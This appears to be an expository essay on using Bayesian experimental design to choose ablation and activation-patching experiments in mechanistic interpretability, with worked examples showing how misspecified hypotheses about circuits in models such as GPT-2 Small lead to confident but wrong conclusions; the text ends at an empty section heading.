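# Bayesian experimental design for neural network mechanisms when every hypothesis is wrong

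## Background: interventions on a network as experiments

Bayesian experimental design is a branch of statistics for choosing experiments. Before collecting any data, an analyst lists the possible answers to a question, gives each one a probability, and works out how much each available experiment should reduce uncertainty about which is right. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) lists successful uses in psychology, physics, neuroscience and engineering, among other fields. The method's guarantees assume that one answer on the list is exactly true. That assumption hardly ever holds for questions about how a neural network computes something, because the answers people can write down are short descriptions of a computation with millions or billions of parts.

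A neural network is a program that consists mostly of numbers, called weights, which an automatic training procedure adjusts until the program performs well. Nobody writes the steps by which it reaches an output, so researchers have to work them out afterwards. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that attempts this, is unusual among the sciences. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) observe in *Causal Abstraction* that researchers already have all the low-level facts. They can read every weight and every activation (the value that a unit takes while the network processes an input), and they can change these values with perfect precision, which nobody can do to the weather or an economy. But they lack a description of the network that a person can understand.

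A single experiment on a network often takes little compute, but there are far too many possible experiments to run them all, so researchers have to choose among them. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Quest for the Right Mediator* that *n* neurons form 2ⁿ combinations, so a group of only 100 neurons has more than 10³⁰ sets to intervene on.

### Circuits, ablation and patching

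Researchers usually treat the network as a graph. In a transformer, which most current language models use, the nodes are attention heads and MLP layers. Attention heads move information between positions in the text, and MLP layers process the information at each position. The edges carry one node's output to another's input. *MechRL* (2026) starts from such a graph and trains an agent to prune its edges. A circuit is a subset of the nodes and edges that, according to the researcher, produces a given behaviour. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for working with circuits, also requires in its definition that the rest of the network be largely irrelevant to the behaviour.

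Testing such a claim takes interventions. An intervention is a deliberate change to the network's internal activity during a run, made to see how the output changes. Mueller and colleagues express the effect of intervening on a component *z* as a difference:

effect = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

Here *x* is the input and *m* is a measure of the output, such as the probability of the correct next word. The component naturally takes the value z₁ on that input, and the researcher replaces it with z₂.

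The common techniques differ in their choice of z₂. An ablation removes a component's contribution or replaces it with an uninformative value. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset, and resample ablation uses its value from a run on a different input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the mean slightly more principled than zero, since zero has no special meaning inside a network.

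Activation patching is more targeted: the researcher copies an activation from a run on one chosen input into a run on another. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". To find where the model retrieves the city, a researcher first runs it on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations. She then runs the Colosseum prompt, but replaces the output of one MLP layer with that layer's saved output from the Louvre run. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that layer carries information about the landmark or its city. She repeats this for every layer.

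An ablation at the same place would be harder to interpret. The activation also encodes that the text is English and that the sentence states a fact about a location, and damaging either piece of information could change the answer. The patch preserves both because the two prompts share them.

A patch that has no effect also needs careful interpretation. Suppose that two components, A and B, can each supply the city. Putting the Louvre value into A alone then changes nothing, because B still supplies Rome, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that A plays no part. The opposite experiment, which copies a Colosseum value into a Louvre run, does reveal A. When a later component needs both A and B, the first experiment is more informative, because damaging either one breaks the behaviour, while restoring either one alone has no effect. Some networks do have redundant components, such as "backup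 heads", which are attention heads that take over when a researcher disables the usual ones. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which the backup compensated for about 70% of the lost effect.

A researcher can test a candidate circuit by ablating everything outside it to see whether the behaviour survives, or by ablating the circuit itself to see whether the behaviour disappears. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) turns these tests into two scores, faithfulness and completeness, using mean ablation for both. A perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and, by the paper's convention, 0 on completeness. The scores depend on the ablation as well as the circuit. *CircuitKIT* warns that changing the type of ablation can change whether a circuit is judged faithful, and can even reverse the ranking of rival methods.

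For years researchers ran these searches largely by hand. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) described the common workflow in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. Researchers pick a behaviour with a dataset and a metric, decide how finely to divide the network, then patch repeatedly to remove the parts that don't matter to the behaviour. Conmy and colleagues automated the last step with an algorithm called ACDC. It works backwards from the output, replaces the activation on one edge at a time with a value from a corrupted input, and permanently deletes the edge if the network's predictions change by less than a set threshold.

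In one of their test cases, the language model GPT-2 Small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a two-digit number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. However, the method was sensitive to the choice of intervention. On two tiny transformers that implement a known algorithm, ACDC did poorly when the intervention used values from corrupted inputs but recovered the circuit perfectly when it used zeros.

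### Causal abstraction

ACDC returns a set of edges but does not identify what the components joined by those edges compute. A causal abstraction is one precise way to describe that computation. It is a simpler causal model whose variables map onto parts of the network, so that matching interventions on the model and the network have matching effects.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the idea with a small task. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the correct output is True if both pairs match or neither does. An obvious algorithm computes one intermediate variable for each pair, recording whether its shapes match, and then checks whether the two variables agree. Geiger and colleagues compare this algorithm with a network that has three hidden layers of eight neurons. Their proposed mapping assigns the first four neurons of the first hidden layer to the variable for the first pair, and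 the other four to the variable for the second pair.

We can test the mapping on the input (square, square; triangle, pentagon). The first pair matches and the second does not, so the output is False. We then set the algorithm's first variable to the value it would have on an input whose first pair does not match. Neither pair now counts as a match, so the algorithm's output becomes True. We make the corresponding change to the network by copying in the activations of the first four neurons from a run on that other input. If the mapping is right, the network's output also becomes True. Geiger and colleagues call this an interchange intervention. It is activation patching in which the algorithm is used to predict the network's output.

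The match is perfect here because the researchers set the network's weights by hand to implement the algorithm. A trained network is not guaranteed to match an algorithm perfectly, and according to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), work on large trained networks aims in practice at approximate abstraction. Researchers often score the match by the share of interchange interventions on which the network and the algorithm give the same output. That share depends on which interventions the researcher includes and how often, so the same algorithm can score well on one set of experiments and badly on another.

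### Updating beliefs over a list of hypotheses

Suppose a researcher has several candidate mechanisms and wants to know which one the network uses. In *Optimal experimental design*, Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk (2024) say that every design problem needs an experiment that produces data and a model used to simulate possible results and assess how useful they would be. They count running a computer simulation as an experiment, so running a network with altered activations also counts. Here, a design is a choice of which component to alter, what value to replace its activation with, and which inputs to run.

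Bayesian design has already been used to choose interventions in causal discovery, the branch of statistics that infers which variables in a system influence which others. *Interventions, Where and How?* (2022) uses it to select both the variable to change and the value to give it. Earlier methods chose only the variable and wasted information by fixing its value arbitrarily, often at 0, which resembles zero ablation in neural networks. The paper's experiments used simulated causal systems, including a gene network, but no neural networks.

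The hypothesis space is the set of candidate mechanisms that receive prior probability. For each hypothesis *h*, the researcher also needs a likelihood, the probability under *h* of each possible outcome *y* of an intervention *d*. Rainforth and colleagues treat outcomes as random because the researcher does not know them before the run, even when the underlying process is deterministic. This applies to a network with fixed weights, which normally returns the same output scores for the same input and intervention. The inputs may also be a random draw from a larger set.

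After the run, Bayes' rule gives the updated, or posterior, probability of each hypothesis:

p(h | y, d) = p(h) p(y | h, d) / p(y | d)

The denominator is the average of p(y | h, d) over all hypotheses, weighted by their prior probabilities. It makes the new probabilities add up to one.

This example uses invented numbers for the Colosseum case. Under hypothesis 1, component A alone retrieves the city. Under hypothesis 2, A has a backup, B, that can usually do the job without it. The researcher starts with a probability of 0.5 on each hypothesis. She patches A with the value from another landmark and observes whether the model's answer changes. The probability of a change is 0.9 under hypothesis 1 and 0.2 under hypothesis 2, where the backup sometimes fails. If the answer changes, the probability of hypothesis 1 rises to 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82. If the answer stays the same, it falls to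 0.05/0.45, or about 0.11.

### Expected information gain

Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, supplied the standard way to judge whether an intervention is a good choice. He used Claude Shannon's information theory to measure an experiment by how much it adds to prior knowledge. He applied the measure to problems where the aim is to learn about the world rather than to reach a decision.

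The central quantity is entropy, H, which measures how uncertain a probability distribution is. It equals −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the possibilities, and its unit is the bit. Two equally likely possibilities have an entropy of 1 bit, and a certainty has an entropy of zero. The expected information gain (EIG) of an intervention is the average fall in entropy over the hypotheses:

EIG(d) = H(h) − Σ p(y | d) H(h | y, d), summed over outcomes *y*

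The same number comes out of a second formula, which looks at the outcomes instead:

EIG(d) = H(y | d) − Σ p(h) H(y | h, d), summed over hypotheses *h*

Both formulas compute the mutual information between hypothesis and outcome, which is how much uncertainty about one falls when the researcher learns the other. They agree because the joint uncertainty about the two is the same whichever the researcher learns first.

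In the example, the hypotheses start with an entropy of 1 bit. The answer changes with probability 0.55, which would leave 0.68 bits, and stays the same with probability 0.45, which would leave 0.50 bits. The average remaining entropy is therefore 0.60 bits, and the EIG is 0.40 bits. The second formula gives the same EIG. The outcome's entropy before the run is 0.99 bits. If the researcher knew which hypothesis held, it would be 0.47 bits under hypothesis 1 and 0.72 bits under hypothesis 2, which averages 0.60 bits, so the difference is again 0.40 bits.

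The second formula shows that an intervention has a high EIG only when the hypotheses make confident predictions about its outcome and disagree with each other. If every hypothesis gives two possible outcomes equal probability, the outcome is very uncertain but the EIG is zero. The EIG is also close to zero if every hypothesis predicts the same outcome with near certainty.

EIG is often hard to compute. Huan and colleagues write that such information-based criteria were still largely intractable half a century ago, and Rainforth and colleagues devote much of their review to approximations. But with only a few hypotheses and possible outcomes, the analyst can compute EIG by adding up the terms.

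In an adaptive study, the researcher computes the EIG of every available intervention, runs the one with the highest value, updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule, and repeats the process with the posterior as her new prior. This usually works better than fixing all the experiments in advance, because each choice uses the results so far. It is not quite optimal because, as Rainforth and colleagues note, the researcher plans only one step ahead and ignores how the current experiment affects what she can learn from later ones.

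### When the truth is not on the list

All these calculations take their probabilities from the hypotheses. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, calls a model correctly specified if some setting of it matches the process that generated the data, and misspecified otherwise. By this definition, a hypothesis space of mechanisms is misspecified when no member gives the true outcome probabilities for every intervention under consideration. A hypothesis that is right about every patch to a single layer can still be wrong about patches to two layers at once.

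More data will not generally fix this. Jewson contrasts it with a badly chosen prior, whose influence fades as results accumulate. Under misspecification the posterior still narrows, but onto whichever candidate is closest to the truth. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) studies two milder forms, outliers in the data and wrong assumptions about noise. With neural networks, the more serious worry is that the hypothesized mechanism itself is wrong.

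Statisticians distinguish three situations, and Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, trace the distinction to a 1994 textbook by José Bernardo and Adrian Smith:

- The truth is in the set, but nobody knows which member it is ("M-closed").
- The truth is outside the set, although someone could write it down. Analysts keep the simpler candidates because they are easier to compute with or to explain ("M-complete").
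- The truth is outside the set and nobody can write it down, for lack of time, expertise or computing power ("M-open").

*Frequentist Oracle Properties of Bayesian Stacking Estimators* (2024) notes that the literature does not entirely agree on the boundary between M-complete and M-open, and neural networks show why it is hard to draw. The hand-built network for the shapes task is clearly M-closed, provided that its algorithm is on the list. An ordinary trained network resembles the M-complete case because its weights are known exactly and determine the result of every intervention. But the only general way to get a prediction from the weights is to run the intervention, and the weights are not the kind of explanation the researcher wants. If she asks for a mechanism in human terms that fits every intervention, she may well be in the M-open case, because nobody has written one down and a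 short one may not exist.

Misspecification is a problem for any Bayesian analysis, but it does more damage when the analyst also uses the model to choose the experiments. In Bayesian design, the analyst uses the same model to predict which data will be useful and then to interpret them, whereas in ordinary inference a wrong model can distort only the interpretation. Rainforth and colleagues attribute the method's sensitivity to misspecification to this double use. In theory, data gathered with a wrong model still support sound conclusions if the model used for the final analysis is right, but Rainforth and colleagues add that in practice this model is usually wrong too.

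They warn that adaptive design can get stuck on similar queries and produce a poor dataset. Bayesian probabilities express uncertainty about which hypothesis in the set is true, but do not account for the possibility that none is. The extreme example in their review is fitting a straight line. When the goal is to estimate the line's slope and height, the criterion always places measurements at the two ends of the input range. This is efficient if the relationship is a line, but if it is a curve, the study never collects the points in the middle that would show the bend.

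The same thing can happen in the Colosseum example. Suppose the network has a third component, C, which can also supply the city, and neither hypothesis mentions it. Patching A and B together would expose the mistake, since both hypotheses give the answer a 0.9 probability of changing, but it would usually stay "Rome". However, this intervention has an EIG of zero because the two hypotheses agree about it. Patching B alone doesn't distinguish them either, since both predict that A will keep the answer in place. So the loop repeatedly patches A, using a different landmark each time. Each unchanged answer multiplies the odds in favour of hypothesis 2 by eight, and after three of them its probability is 0.998.

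## Writing down hypotheses that are only approximately true

In the Colosseum example, the researcher started with known probabilities, such as a 90% chance that patching component A changes the answer if A works alone. A circuit diagram shows only components and the connections between them, but applying Bayes' rule requires a probability for every possible result of every intervention. To turn the diagram into probabilities, the researcher has to decide which outcome to measure, which inputs to sample, what effect to expect from each intervention, and how far the results may differ from that expectation.

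### From a circuit to a likelihood

Indirect object identification (IOI) is a common test case. The model reads a prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" and should continue with "Mary". Earlier researchers traced this behaviour in GPT-2 Small to a circuit of 26 attention heads. Some of these heads, called name movers, copy the correct name to the output. Suppose we want to test the hypothesis that only the name movers do this copying. We then need to specify how probable each result of ablating them would be if the hypothesis were true.

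The simplest outcome to record is whether the answer flips, meaning that "Mary" stops being the model's top choice. The logit difference, which is the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its score for "John", is more detailed. An ablation can cut this difference from four to one without flipping the answer, and recording only flips would miss the change. But a hypothesis needs only one probability per intervention to predict flips, while it needs a whole distribution to predict logit differences. Researchers also often divide a circuit's effect by the full model's effect, which is riskier because the ratio can be extreme when the full model's effect is small. If the full model's effect on a prompt is 0.1 and the circuit's is 0.4, the ratio is 4, although the two differ by only 0.3. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) found that extremely poor scores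 on single prompts often come from this definition rather than from a defect in the circuit.

A flip probability is a share of prompts, so it is defined only once the researcher specifies the population she draws them from. "Sentences in which one person gives something to another" is a much wider population than "the Mary and John sentence with other names", and the flip rate may differ between the two.

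To predict the effect of head A, she also has to specify the intervention exactly, including the direction of the patch and the prompt that supplies the new value. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove that the loss from patching a head's altered value into the ordinary run equals the gain from the reverse patch plus an interaction term, which measures how much the head's effect depends on the state of the rest of the network. They ranked the heads of GPT-2 Small by each measure. On a grammar task where the two prompts differ in a single word, the correlation between the rankings was 0.996. On IOI, where the altered prompt differed more, it was 0.509, and in the larger GPT-2 Medium it fell to 0.15.

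The diagram can also be ambiguous. An arrow between two components may mean that this connection matters, or only that both components do. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested circuits under both readings. Keeping every outgoing connection of the selected components, instead of only the selected connections, raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

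The remaining term, the noise, has two sources, since the network itself adds no randomness. The ablation does more damage on some prompts than on others, and the researcher doesn't know which kind she will draw. The hypothesis also leaves things out, so even the average over all prompts will differ from the average it predicts.

More data reduce only the sampling error. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the logit difference varies across prompts with a standard deviation of 2, and that the hypothesis's predictions of the average are typically off by 0.5. With 100 prompts, the sampling error is 2/√100 = 0.2, and the combined typical error is √(0.2² + 0.5²), or about 0.54. An analyst who treated the hypothesis's error as independent noise on every prompt would get 0.21. She would then count a miss of 0.6 as strong evidence against the hypothesis, even though it is close to the typical error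 of 0.54.

It is best to avoid probabilities of exactly 0 and 1. Taken literally, the diagram implies that removing the name movers always flips the answer. A single unflipped answer would then reduce the hypothesis's probability to zero, and no later result could raise it.

### Why exact truth is rare

In the IOI circuit, that unflipped answer is quite likely, because GPT-2 Small has backup name movers. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) measured how much these backups disturb the usual test. They patched heads with values from an alternative prompt and recorded how far the logit difference fell. The backups scored 0.74 and the primary name movers, which normally supply the answer, only 0.14, because the backups make up for most of the loss when the primaries are patched. The researchers then averaged over runs in which they held some later heads at their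 ordinary values so that those heads could not compensate. The primaries now scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60. The hypothesis that the name movers carry the answer therefore describes the second experiment fairly well but the first poorly.

A researcher can't easily list the backups in advance, because measurements of single components in the intact network can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from a component that does nothing (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026, *Conditional Co-Ablation*). Their method removes the primary heads first and then looks for components whose ablation has become more damaging. It also worked on eight models outside the GPT-2 family. A hypothesis that a backup takes over completely would still be inexact. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found imperfect compensation across model sizes and families.

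The effects of ablations don't add up, and backups are only one example of this. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* reports that ablating all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 Small on IOI lowered the logit difference by 3.68, while ablating only the 26 heads in the circuit lowered it by more. If each head in the circuit made its own separate contribution, we would not expect more ablation to do less harm. The same paper examined 129 small transformers compiled from known programs, and in 99 of them the interaction term was practically zero for every component and input pair. Exactly true hypotheses are easiest to write for hand-built networks like these, so success on them is weak evidence about trained networks.

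The mechanism may also change with the input. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, wrote 32 variants of four tasks by changing the syntax, complexity or subject matter. They found a circuit for each variant in up to three models and tested it on other variants of the same task. In 43 of 136 pairs, each circuit worked on the other's prompts. In 86 pairs only one did, and in 7 neither did. One of the larger failures was in a task where the model reads which object is in which box and then names the object in a given box. A circuit found on questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

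The 7 cases where transfer failed in both directions are the clearest evidence of separate mechanisms, because when transfer fails in only one direction, one mechanism may contain the other. A circuit with a good faithfulness score may also be a mixture of mechanisms. Rai and colleagues searched for a single circuit on a half-and-half mix of arithmetic and box questions. The circuit they found scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on box questions, although the circuit for arithmetic alone scored −0.17 on box questions and the circuit for box questions alone scored 0.12 on arithmetic.

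Other studies support the same conclusion but rely more on comparing lists of edges. Wu and colleagues found that sentence templates for one grammar task fell into two groups in GPT-2 Small, whose circuits barely overlapped. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-2's IOI circuits depend strongly on the order in which the two people's roles appear, while Pythia's depend more on surface wording. But different edges do not always mean different computations. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models on a copying task, varying only how common the words were. The circuits looked different, yet they worked on each other's inputs, and in all but the smallest model a shared core recovered at least 99% of their performance. The same tests did detect a difference in small transformers that used two rules. *Tracking Equivalent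 Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) cites work showing that one algorithm can match several circuits and one circuit can match several algorithms, so several hypotheses on a list may fit equally well. Rai and colleagues' failed transfers are harder to explain this way, because the circuit stopped working.

Describing the network in finer detail does not remove the problem. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP layers with circuits made of single neurons, across six tasks and five models. The coarse circuits were consistent within a task, but ablating another task's circuit did about as much damage as ablating the task's own. Neuron-level circuits were more specific to their task but much less consistent within it. A researcher who predicts a large loss from ablating a coarse circuit will often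 be right, but a rival hypothesis may imply the same loss.

### Measuring how wrong a hypothesis is

Exact causal abstraction is all or nothing, since one mismatched intervention is enough to break it. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, replaced the yes-or-no test with a distance. If the network and the simpler model take the same inputs, their definition comes down to this:

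error = max over *i* and *x* of d( τ(L(x, i)), H(x, ω(i)) )

L is the network and H is the simpler causal model. The researcher runs the network on input *x* under intervention *i* and uses the map τ to translate the resulting activations into values of H's variables. She also uses the map ω to translate the intervention, and applies the translated intervention to H. She then measures the distance *d* between the two results. H is an approximate abstraction with tolerance α if this distance never exceeds α for any allowed intervention and any input. When α is zero, the abstraction is exact.

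Beckers and colleagues leave the choice of *d* open because it depends on what the researcher cares about. A researcher uninterested in one of H's variables can give errors in it a weight of zero. They also consider the worst case too strict for many purposes, and they define versions that average over inputs and over the different ways of carrying out the same high-level intervention. Their example is setting a room to 70°F. A heater with a fan will almost never do this by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, so it would be odd to judge a model of the room by that case. Similarly, many different activations can set one variable of a causal model to the same value, and some of them would never arise in an ordinary run.

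Later definitions also average over interventions. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) and *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) both do this with an explicit probability distribution. The error then depends on the network, the simpler model and the chosen distribution of interventions.

Researchers mostly report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interchange interventions with matching outputs. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) calls it a graded measure of abstraction, and *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) still describes it similarly. IIA is a special case of the averaged definitions in which the distance is 0 when the outputs match and 1 when they don't, and every pair of inputs in the dataset counts equally.

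IIA also offers a simple way to set an error term. If hypotheses of a certain kind have matched about 90% of outputs in pilot runs, a researcher can give the predicted output a probability of 0.9 and divide the remaining 0.1 among the others. This is reasonable only if the failures are spread fairly evenly across inputs. An IIA of 0.7 could mean the algorithm fails at random on three interventions in ten, or that it is always right on one kind of input and always wrong on another. In the second case, a likelihood of 0.7 is wrong for every input, although it is right on average.

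### Faithful hypotheses and strong ones

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) addressed this problem in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*. They trained GPT-2 Small to add three numbers, X, Y and Z, each between 1 and 10. Then they tested whether each of the model's 12 layers held the numbers separately, the sum of two of them, or the total. For each possibility, they searched the layer's activations for a set of directions that behaved like the proposed variable and computed the IIA.

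Up to layer 4, the hypotheses with separate numbers did well. By layer 11, only the total worked. In the layers between, every hypothesis except the total was partly right, and X + Y was the most accurate of the three pair sums, probably because the network processes tokens from left to right and has no information about Z when it processes Y. The total had an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 1 at every layer, but this is not impressive, because a causal model whose only internal variable is the final answer doesn't describe how the network computes that answer.

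Pîslar and colleagues' solution was a combined model, which divides the inputs into groups and gives each group its own causal model. One group might use "add X and Y first", another "add Y and Z first", and any leftover inputs go to the trivial model. They measure faithfulness by the IIA, and strength by the share of inputs that do not go to the trivial model. Increasing strength usually reduces faithfulness. Sending every input to the trivial model gives perfect faithfulness but no strength, while sending every input to a single nontrivial model gives full strength but usually some mistakes.

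To build a combination, they set a minimum faithfulness and, for each candidate, greedily collected as many inputs as possible without falling below it. They assigned the largest group to its candidate, then repeated the procedure on the remaining inputs. They also ran the method on a logic task with 64 possible inputs. At perfect faithfulness, single models covered at most half of the inputs, while two combinations covered 75% and 88%. When they lowered the minimum to 0.8, the combinations lost this advantage because every model covered all the inputs.

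These are toy tasks, small enough for the researchers to test every pair of inputs. The researchers also used the results to divide the inputs. Choosing interventions in advance requires a rule for predicting which mechanism a new prompt will use, and a list of inputs sorted by their results does not provide that rule. But the trade-off applies directly to likelihoods. A researcher can make a hypothesis safer by weakening its predictions, but this also lowers the EIG of the interventions that could have tested it.

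### What a probability means when every hypothesis is false

On the standard reading, a hypothesis's probability is the probability that it is true. Vassend (2018), in *New Semantics for Bayesian Inference*, points out that on this reading, a researcher who knows that every hypothesis on the list is false cannot coherently give one of them a probability of 0.5, because each must get zero. Yet scientists routinely give positive probabilities to straight lines and family trees that they know to be simplifications.

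One repair is to read the probability assigned to a hypothesis as the probability that it is the closest to the truth of those on the list. Another, which Vassend credits to the philosopher Jan Sprenger, is to read it as the probability that the hypothesis would be true if one of those on the list were. Vassend argues that each reading can be translated into the other, because the first requires ranking hypotheses by similarity to the truth and the second requires ranking possible worlds by similarity to the actual world. Niiniluoto (2021) replied that this is basically correct but that the technical details need correction.

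Both readings make the probability depend on the researcher's purpose. Vassend's example is fitting a straight line to the relation between air pressure and wind speed in tropical storms, when the real relation is a curve. An engineer designing a building to survive the wind needs a line whose largest error is small, which rules out very steep lines. If only the smallest error mattered, any line that crossed the curve would be perfect, and steep lines would be good candidates. The sensible prior probabilities therefore differ between the two cases, even though the background knowledge and the list of lines are the same.

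For the probability of a neural mechanism, then, the researcher has to state over which interventions and inputs she measures closeness, and by what distance. Bayes' rule, however, comes with a distance of its own. De Blasi and Walker (2013) take the target of inference under misspecification to be the hypothesis with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. This divergence is the average penalty, in bits, for using the hypothesis's probabilities in place of the real ones. If π(d) is the share of the study that goes to intervention *d*, and p₀ stands for the real probabilities, the divergence of hypothesis *h* is

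D(h) = Σ π(d) Σ p₀(y | d) log₂ [ p₀(y | d) / p(y | h, d) ], summed over interventions *d* and outcomes *y*

The best-fitting hypothesis is the one with the smallest D. With enough data from independent prompts, the posterior usually concentrates on it, whichever distance the researcher wanted to minimize. If she wanted the mechanism with the smallest worst-case error, ordinary updating may give her a different one.

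Vassend objects to reading the prior as the probability that *h* is the best hypothesis on the list. The likelihood p(y | h, d) assumes that *h* is true, whereas the statement that *h* is the best on the list doesn't imply any probability for the result. The prior and the likelihood are therefore about different things, and Bayes' rule cannot simply combine them. He proposes keeping the probability on *h* itself and changing only what the number expresses. Bayes' rule can then be used, but the likelihood is still computed as though *h* were true, so it is safer to treat a posterior as a ranking of the candidates than as calibrated odds. *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (2019) says that a posterior close to one means only that a model "seems less useless than the rest".

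### An invented example with three heads

The following example and its numbers are invented. A researcher is studying three attention heads, A, B and C, in a language model. Hypothesis A is that head A carries the answer to the output, and hypothesis B is that head B does. She gives each hypothesis a prior probability of 0.5, so every other mechanism has a prior probability of zero. In each experiment she ablates one head, runs a prompt drawn at random from a fixed set, and records whether the answer flips.

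| Intervention | Flip probability under hypothesis A | Flip probability under hypothesis B | Real flip probability | EIG (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.53 |
| Ablate B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.53 |
| Ablate C | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0 |

The two diagrams alone would imply probabilities of 1 and 0, but the researcher put 0.9 and 0.1 in the table to allow for unusual prompts and for errors in the hypotheses. She expects ablating C to flip the answer 5% of the time, since almost any ablation does some damage.

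She cannot see the column of real probabilities, and neither hypothesis matches any of its values. All three heads matter, and their real probabilities add up to 1.2, so on some prompts ablating either of two heads must flip the answer. A combined model that assigned each prompt to a single head would therefore also be wrong. If the distance is the gap between the predicted and real flip probabilities, hypothesis A is off by 0.5, 0.2 and 0.45 for the three ablations, and hypothesis B by 0.3, 0.6 and 0.45. By the worst-case definition, hypothesis A is slightly closer to the truth, because its largest error is 0.5 and hypothesis B's is 0.6.

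The EIG calculation uses only the two columns of predictions. Before ablating A, the researcher puts the probability of a flip at 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit. If she knew which hypothesis held, the entropy of the outcome would be 0.47 bits under either hypothesis, so the EIG is 0.53 bits. By symmetry, ablating B has the same EIG. These values depend heavily on how much error she allows for. With 0.7 and 0.3 in place of 0.9 and 0.1, the EIG of each ablation would drop to 0.12 bits.

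The outcome of ablating head C has an entropy of 0.29 bits both before the run and under either hypothesis, so the expected information gain (EIG) is zero. By this criterion, she has no reason to ablate C, even though doing so would flip half of the answers, ten times as many as either hypothesis predicts.

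## How the choice of interventions can make a wrong mechanism look certain

Suppose the researcher first ablates head A on 20 prompts and the answer flips on 8 of them, which matches the real rate of 40%. The probability of a flip is 0.9 under hypothesis A and 0.1 under hypothesis B, so each flip multiplies the odds for hypothesis A by nine, and each of the 12 unflipped answers divides them by nine. She ends with odds of 9⁴, or 6,561 to 1, in favour of hypothesis B.

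A colleague with the same two hypotheses and even prior begins with head B. She also runs 20 prompts and gets 6 flips, which again matches the real rate. The 14 unflipped answers now favour hypothesis A and the 6 flips favour hypothesis B, so her odds are 9⁸, or about 43 million, to 1 in favour of hypothesis A.

Both researchers applied Bayes' rule correctly, and neither had an unlucky sample. Each ablation flips fewer than half of the answers, which is more likely if the ablated head does nothing than if it does everything. The only other hypothesis on the list is that the answer depends on the other head, so each researcher becomes almost certain that it depends on the head she did not ablate.

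### Where beliefs settle

*Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) shows that when no hypothesis is true, the posterior in the long run concentrates, under certain conditions, on the hypotheses with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. Berk called this set the asymptotic carrier. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extends the result to models that no finite number of parameters can describe, and also studies how fast the posterior concentrates.

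With two hypotheses the reason is easy to see. After a series of runs, the odds for hypothesis A over hypothesis B satisfy

log₂ odds = log₂ prior odds + Σ log₂ [ p(yᵢ | A, dᵢ) / p(yᵢ | B, dᵢ) ], summed over runs *i*

Each run adds one term, and over many runs the average term approaches its expected value, the divergence of hypothesis B minus the divergence of hypothesis A. If that difference is 0.1 bits, then after 200 runs the odds have doubled about 20 times and are near a million to one. Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, give a general version of this argument, in which the probability of every worse-fitting hypothesis shrinks exponentially.

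The odds therefore depend on the number of runs and how much better one hypothesis fits than the other, not on how well the better one fits. A hypothesis can have a posterior of 0.9999 and still predict badly if its rivals predict worse.

Esponda and Pouzo illustrate the result with a coin that lands heads half the time. A learner who considers only the probabilities 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 will become certain of 0.6. If she considers only 0.25 and 0.75, which fit equally well, her beliefs will swing forever between near-certainty in one and near-certainty in the other. Berk's original paper contained an example of this kind.

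Some wrong assumptions in a model do little damage. Kleijn and van der Vaart study curve estimation when measurement errors are wrongly assumed to follow a normal distribution. If the real errors average zero and are not too extreme, and the true curve is among the candidates, the posterior still concentrates around that curve. A researcher who has the right mechanism and the wrong noise distribution may be in a similar position, but leaving the true mechanism off the list of hypotheses is more serious.

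The general theorems need technical conditions, and *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) uses examples to show that the usual condition on the prior is not enough. A short list of hypotheses with no probabilities of 0 or 1 avoids most of these difficulties, but the researcher still has to draw a fresh prompt for each run. The network adds no randomness, so ten runs of one prompt give only one result, and counting them as ten would inflate the odds.

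### The shares of the interventions decide the winner

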